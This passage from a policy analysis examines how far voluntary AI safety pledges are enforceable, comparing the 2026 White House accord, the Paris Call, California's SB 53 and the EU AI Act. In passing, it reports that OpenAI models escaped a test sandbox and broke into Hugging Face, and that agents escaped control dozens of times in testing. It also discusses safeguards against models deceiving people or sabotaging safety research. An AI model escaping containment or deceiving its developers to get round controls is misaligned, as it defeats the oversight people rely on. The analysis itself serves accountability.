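A stronger test would compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar companies that did not. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied Responsible Care, which the industry's trade association set up after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The disaster had damaged the reputation of even those chemical companies with good safety records.

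Members of Responsible Care promised to follow shared codes of practice on safety and the environment. At the time of the study, the programme had no sanctions for members that failed to follow the codes, which makes it a useful comparison for the Seoul commitments.

American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these figures to compare members with non-members, adjusting for each factory's size, its type of business and how harmful its chemicals were. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, so comparing pollution levels alone would have been unfair to the programme. King and Lenox therefore also compared how quickly companies improved. They found no sign that joining helped, and members seemed, if anything, to improve more slowly than non-members.

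We would expect this result if some companies joined to look responsible. Heavy polluters had more to gain from that, and the programme had no penalties for members that broke their promises. The trade association later required outside certification, so the result applies only to the original programme.

The result may be too pessimistic as a guide to Seoul. Reputation should affect a small group of famous companies, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, more than a large chemical industry that sells mostly to other businesses and includes many companies unknown to the public. The AI companies are also closely watched, and journalists noticed within days that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. In addition, the Seoul signatories made their promises to two governments, not just to a trade association.

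In another respect it may be too optimistic. Chemical companies had to report their emissions by law, which gave outsiders a common measure of each factory's performance. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so it would be harder to detect a Seoul signatory letting its safeguards slip than a factory releasing more toxic waste.

The study also shows why counting safety frameworks is not enough to tell whether a pledge changed behaviour. Adopting a framework is roughly equivalent to a chemical company adopting its industry's codes. King and Lenox measured pollution and found that members' promises had not led them to reduce it more than non-members did. Nobody can yet run the same test for Seoul, partly because there are few comparable non-signatories, and the best known are Chinese companies that operate under different rules.

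### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies were already connected to the Seoul commitments, SpaceX through xAI, which it now owns. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in Seoul but did not sign the accord.

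The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and should make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

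This fills an important gap in the Seoul text, which allows a company to answer that no outsider takes part. It also sends the findings to directors, who can overrule managers. The accord is weaker in other ways. Mascellino's summary mentions no thresholds, no duty to publish a framework and no promise to pause. An auditor might confirm that a company's controls work as designed without asking whether the model is too dangerous to release.

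Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the audit, and still say it had complied. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can perform them. The criticism is still sound, because two companies could make the same claim after very different checks.

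The auditor's report goes to the board committee. Mascellino does not mention any duty to send it to the government or publish it, so outsiders might learn that an audit took place but not what it found. In Seoul, companies at least promised some public reporting.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked about models not used for good, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for misleading consumers. Trump's answer was about misuse of AI, and the agencies he named would not help much if a company failed to hire an auditor.

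Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Korea Herald, *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact*, 2026). The closest thing to an overseer so far is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

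On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Have its own staff team watching over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish its schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
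| End of January 2027 | Set the minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Convene independent directors to check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) |

The order is a little odd, since an auditor could start work a month before the company settles the standards for its controls. The auditor also has no set date for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for any findings.

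Reports disagree on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan says the pledges remain voluntary, and a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Whether the dates are binding makes little practical difference without a known penalty.

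Deadlines may still influence companies, as the Paris deadline seems to have done for several Seoul signatories. A deadline gives journalists a day to ask whether a company has, for example, hired an auditor, which is hard to answer vaguely. The Seoul experience also suggests that meeting a deadline is weak evidence of the quality of the result.

Experts disagreed about the accord when it was signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes two engineers and computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord's intention balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents as a sign of what could happen as models improve.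 Alex Pascal, who heads a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws. But on the day Trump signed it, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

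Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, had a policy of outside reviews. Google and Meta will be a better test, because in July the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to arrange audits. If both hire auditors by the deadline, that will be reasonable evidence that the accord changed something, though they might also be preparing for regulation, since state and federal proposals include outside audits.

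### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed but Google, Meta, the United States and China had not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

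The alerts could improve on the Seoul commitments, which do not require companies to report incidents. If one developer's agents escaped from a test environment, a prompt warning could help other developers check their own systems. But a company would have to decide that an incident is serious and then admit to it. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the choice about testing open, much as "as appropriate" does in the Seoul text.

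The Dumfries House Principles are more general. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, and also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by early December.

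It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and LaCasse mentions no auditor, reporting duty or penalty. A principle such as prudence can guide a company that already wants to be careful, but showing that a company had broken it would be almost impossible. King Charles said the talks had included "robust debate", and companies that have discussed their disagreements may find it easier to agree on firmer commitments later.

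The table compares the three new pledges with Seoul on the four parts of an enforcement loop.

| Part of the loop | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Thresholds that each company sets | Internal standards that each company sets | No common risk limits | Ten general principles |
| Someone charged with checking | Nobody appointed | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None reported |
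| Information that reaches the checker | Public reports with exceptions, and more detail for trusted actors "as appropriate" | Reports to a board committee | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None reported |
| Consequence that corrects a breach | Company halts its own model; none if it fails to | Board committee oversees repairs; none stated if it fails to | None reported | None reported |

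The White House accord comes closest to a complete process of checking and correction, but almost all of it happens inside the company. It could work well where directors are independent and willing to confront managers. If the directors ignored a bad audit, nobody else would have authority under the accord to step in, and outsiders might never find out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all five of the AI pledges discussed here, beginning with the White House commitments of 2023. That may show a consistent interest in safety, and both companies score well in most comparisons. It also shows that a company can keep signing pledges without explaining how it kept the earlier ones, which none of the three new pledges is reported to require.

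## Which parts of the pledge can a regulator now enforce?

California and the European Union can now enforce large parts of what companies promised in Seoul, but only through their own laws. California can fine a large developer that has no safety framework or doesn't follow the one it published. The European Commission can also question whether a framework is good enough. The pause commitment is harder to enforce. California can hold a company to a pause only if the company's own framework promises one, and in Europe the company first judges for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable.

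The table matches each Seoul commitment with the closest duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, together with the Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. No fine under either law for breaking a safety framework is publicly known.

| Commitment | California | European Union | Left without an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Summary of assessments at release; regular summaries to the state on internal use | Assessment before release and throughout the model's life | Testing during training, in California |
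| II. Set thresholds | Company describes its thresholds and must apply them | Measurable risk tiers, which the company justifies to the regulator | Input from home governments |
| III. Explain safeguards | Company describes its safeguards and must apply them | Safeguards must keep risks acceptable | Little |
| IV. Halt if safeguards fail | Only if the company's framework promises it | Company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | A pause that the company cannot remove, in California |
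| V. Keep improving | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly assessment of the framework | How much to invest |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Internal governance; protection for whistleblowers | Defined responsibilities and adequate resources | Little |
| VII. Report publicly | Public framework and release report, with redactions explained | Full documents for the regulator; public summaries only where needed | Sharing detail with home governments |
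| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Release report covers outside evaluators | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | The role of academics, civil society and the public |

### What California requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the legal publication Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage severe risks and to follow the practices they disclose. The think tank Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability.

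The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds are easier to apply than the Seoul definition, under which frontier AI has to match the most advanced models. But the law doesn't cover a developer that achieves the same capabilities without crossing the computing threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

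A large developer has five main duties:

- **Framework.** It publishes a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights.
- **Release report.** By the day it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A model card can serve as this report.
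- **Internal use.** It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These stay confidential.
- **Incidents.** It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it alerts a suitable authority within 24 hours.
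- **Honesty.** It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

A catastrophic risk is one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

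The release report adds a disclosure deadline, which the Seoul text lacks. A developer that published its model card weeks after releasing a covered model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably breach SB 53. Calling the release "experimental" would be unlikely to help, because the law exempts outside access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The law is also stricter than the pledge about withholding information. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Seoul signatories can withhold sensitive information without telling anyone.

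### What counts as a violation?

A developer can violate SB 53 by failing to publish or submit a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

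Because companies write their own frameworks, they also decide much of what can count as a violation. If a framework says the company will test every new model for biological risks before release, the Attorney General has a clear promise to compare with the company's conduct. If it says only that the company may run such a test, skipping the test doesn't violate the framework. xAI's 2025 pause clause was worded so loosely that it would have been almost useless to a prosecutor.

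The law could therefore reward vagueness, because it gives developers a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever possible. A company can't leave thresholds or security out of its framework without breaking the law, since both are among the ten required subjects. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach to each subject, and sets no minimum standard for that approach.

A company may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is close to the Seoul update clause with a deadline added. The company doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice, and it can cite competition as its reason. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking this rule, and California then had no pause clause to enforce against it.

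The Attorney General also needs to find out about violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wanted stronger federal rules, but the statute supports its reading, since no official routinely inspects a developer's test records.

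Whistleblowers may partly make up for this. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. These employees are the most likely to know that a company skipped a test. The same late amendments removed protection for contractors, even though outside testers may know just as much.

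Supporters of California's SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that regulating too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies use their expertise to design their own safety practices, and the state gains some power to check their claims. But the report also finds that California needs to be better able to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

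### The first complaint under SB 53

The first public test of the law came within six weeks, in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

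OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while its previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

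Outsiders could at least check OpenAI's defence, since the company had published both its framework and its interpretation. But a company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day has considerable freedom to decide what it promised. A court might reject the interpretation, and the rule against misleading statements gives the company some reason to be careful. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

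The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty has become public, so the allegation is unproven. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars, which would require several violations because each is capped at $1 million. The statute doesn't specify whether an unsafe release counts as one violation or as one for each missing safeguard.

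### What California did after the Hugging Face break-in

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the kind of event many people would expect a frontier AI law to cover. Under the law, companies have to report three of the four kinds of critical safety incident only when someone dies or is injured, or when a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Late amendments narrowed the definitions to these cases.

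Whether the fourth kind applies is open to some dispute. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test, but that test measured how well the models could hack, and was not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. Anyone relying on this kind would still have to show that the models used deception and that catastrophic risk rose materially as a result.

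Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 strengthened to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, with stricter cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. The change would give legal force to the weakest part of commitment I, on assessing risks during training. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary.

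State prosecutors meanwhile used their general powers to investigate OpenAI. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

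California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so the state could still use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. The older laws also allow the state to ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for a fine.

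Some of the allegations describe conduct close to a breach of the pledge. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts these claims, it will make findings on subjects covered by commitments I, III and VI without having to decide whether OpenAI kept its pledge to the British and South Korean governments.

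OpenAI disputes the suit. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta's complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has struggled to get the records that a checker of the Seoul commitments would need.

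Four non-profit groups had filed a separate suit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The first four companies signed the Seoul commitments, and SpaceX owns a company that did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. Private groups can't claim penalties under SB 53, so this case also relies on the broader Unfair Competition Law.

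The non-profits use the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Courts could decide that such statements help to prove the companies knew about the danger. Other developers might then be more reluctant to publish what they know, which would make commitment VII harder to keep.

### What the European rules add

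The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, whatever its revenue and wherever it is based.

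The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. For the most capable models, the Code's safety and security chapter works as follows:

1. The company writes a framework with risk tiers, its equivalent of thresholds. The tiers have to be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one has to be a tier that the model has not yet reached.
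2. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming the framework.
3. It assesses the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model further only if they are.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, explaining that decision. In limited circumstances it may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

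The Code's measurable tiers are a firmer version of the Seoul text's closing sentence on thresholds. Under the Code, the AI Office receives both the framework and the report, so it can assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. Outside evaluators must normally take part too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

In August 2025, the Commission's list of companies that had signed the whole Code included eight Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one most relevant to the pledge. Meta refused to sign, and the other ten were not on the list. The chapter's duties apply only to companies that have a model with systemic risk, and a signature doesn't show that a company has one.

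The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

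The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the main delay was to the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those rules cover uses such as recruitment and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, whose August start date therefore appears unchanged.

Europe requires less public disclosure than the pledge does. The AI Office sees the full documents, but companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires companies to publish more than Europe does, but the AI Office has more power than California's regulators to question the documents.

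### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that operates in more than one of these states could therefore face prosecutors in each for breaching the same framework.

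South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. This turns part of commitment I into law in one of the two countries that announced the pledge. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would allow at least a year before imposing any. The ministry can also investigate and order corrections, which may matter more to a company such as Naver than the fine.

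Britain, the other host, still has no comparable law.

### What happens if a company relaxes a threshold?

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model raises beginners' success rate at a harmless substitute for weapons work by 10 percentage points or more. The company's new model raises that rate by 15 points, and the safeguards aren't ready. On 1 March 2027, the company changes the limit to 20 points. It releases the model on 8 March and publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change on 29 March.

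Under the pledge, the company can argue that it has done nothing wrong. The update clause allows it to redraw a threshold if it publishes the change and the reasons. The model's risk is below the new limit, as commitment IV requires. This argument is fairly good if new research showed that the substitute task was much easier than real weapons work, but poor, at least on the narrow reading of the clause, if the company was responding to a rival's launch. Nobody is assigned to decide which reason was the real one, and there is no penalty in either case.

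In California, the company published the new framework within the 30 days allowed. It also owed a release report by 8 March with a summary of its test results, so readers could have learned of the 15-point increase three weeks before they learned that the limit had moved. If the company had released the model before changing the limit, it would have broken the framework in force on the day of release and could face a fine of up to $1 million. Because it changed the limit first, it can claim that it followed its framework. The Attorney General could reply that a change nobody outside the company had seen shouldn't count, and the statute doesn't settle the point. The justification for the change can be weak, as long as it isn't misleading.

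If the company has signed the European Code, the AI Office should have the new framework and a report explaining why the risk is acceptable by 8 March, five business days after the change. The office could ask why 20 points is a safe limit, request the research behind it and test the model. If the answers were poor, the Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, or fine it for failing to reduce the risk as the Act requires. Of the three regimes, only the European one gives a regulator the power to challenge the threshold itself.

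### Why the suspension of Claude Fable 5 was not enforcement of the pledge

The US government has already forced a Seoul signatory to withdraw models, but not for breaking a safety commitment. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an order to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic described it as an export-control directive based on national security powers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

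The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the withdrawal was based on an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, in a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means technology reaching people or countries that should not have it.

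Commitment IV addresses a different problem, and its test doesn't depend on the user's nationality. A company would breach it by offering a model that could help an American build a biological weapon, but an order limited to foreigners could leave that model available to Americans. The government could also restrict a model whose risks were well below its developer's threshold. The public explanations don't refer to Anthropic's framework or the Seoul commitments.

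The order also lacked most of what a penalty needs to help enforce a promise. There was no published standard to show other developers what to avoid, and outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had fixed anything by 30 June. The order did show that a government can take a leading model off the market very quickly, a power the pledge gives nobody. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a "statutory process" that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

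### What still has no enforcer

For most signatories, the pause is still voluntary. The European rule is stronger than California's because a company can't remove it by rewriting its framework. But it concerns models meant for the EU market, so the Commission would have less power over a dangerous model that a company in California trained and used only internally. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

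Nobody enforces the promise to set thresholds with input from home governments, because neither SB 53 nor the European Code requires companies to seek that input. The United States, home to most of the signatories, has no federal law requiring them to have thresholds.

These laws may be hard to enforce against some signatories, including the five in China and the United Arab Emirates. California's definitions don't exclude foreign companies, and Europe's rules apply to anyone who sells there, but a regulator has little leverage over a developer with few customers or assets in its territory. By late 2025, only G42 among those five had published the framework it had pledged. Smaller American signatories may be exempt from most of SB 53 because their revenue is below its threshold.

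Congress could close some of these gaps. Its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the federal government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.
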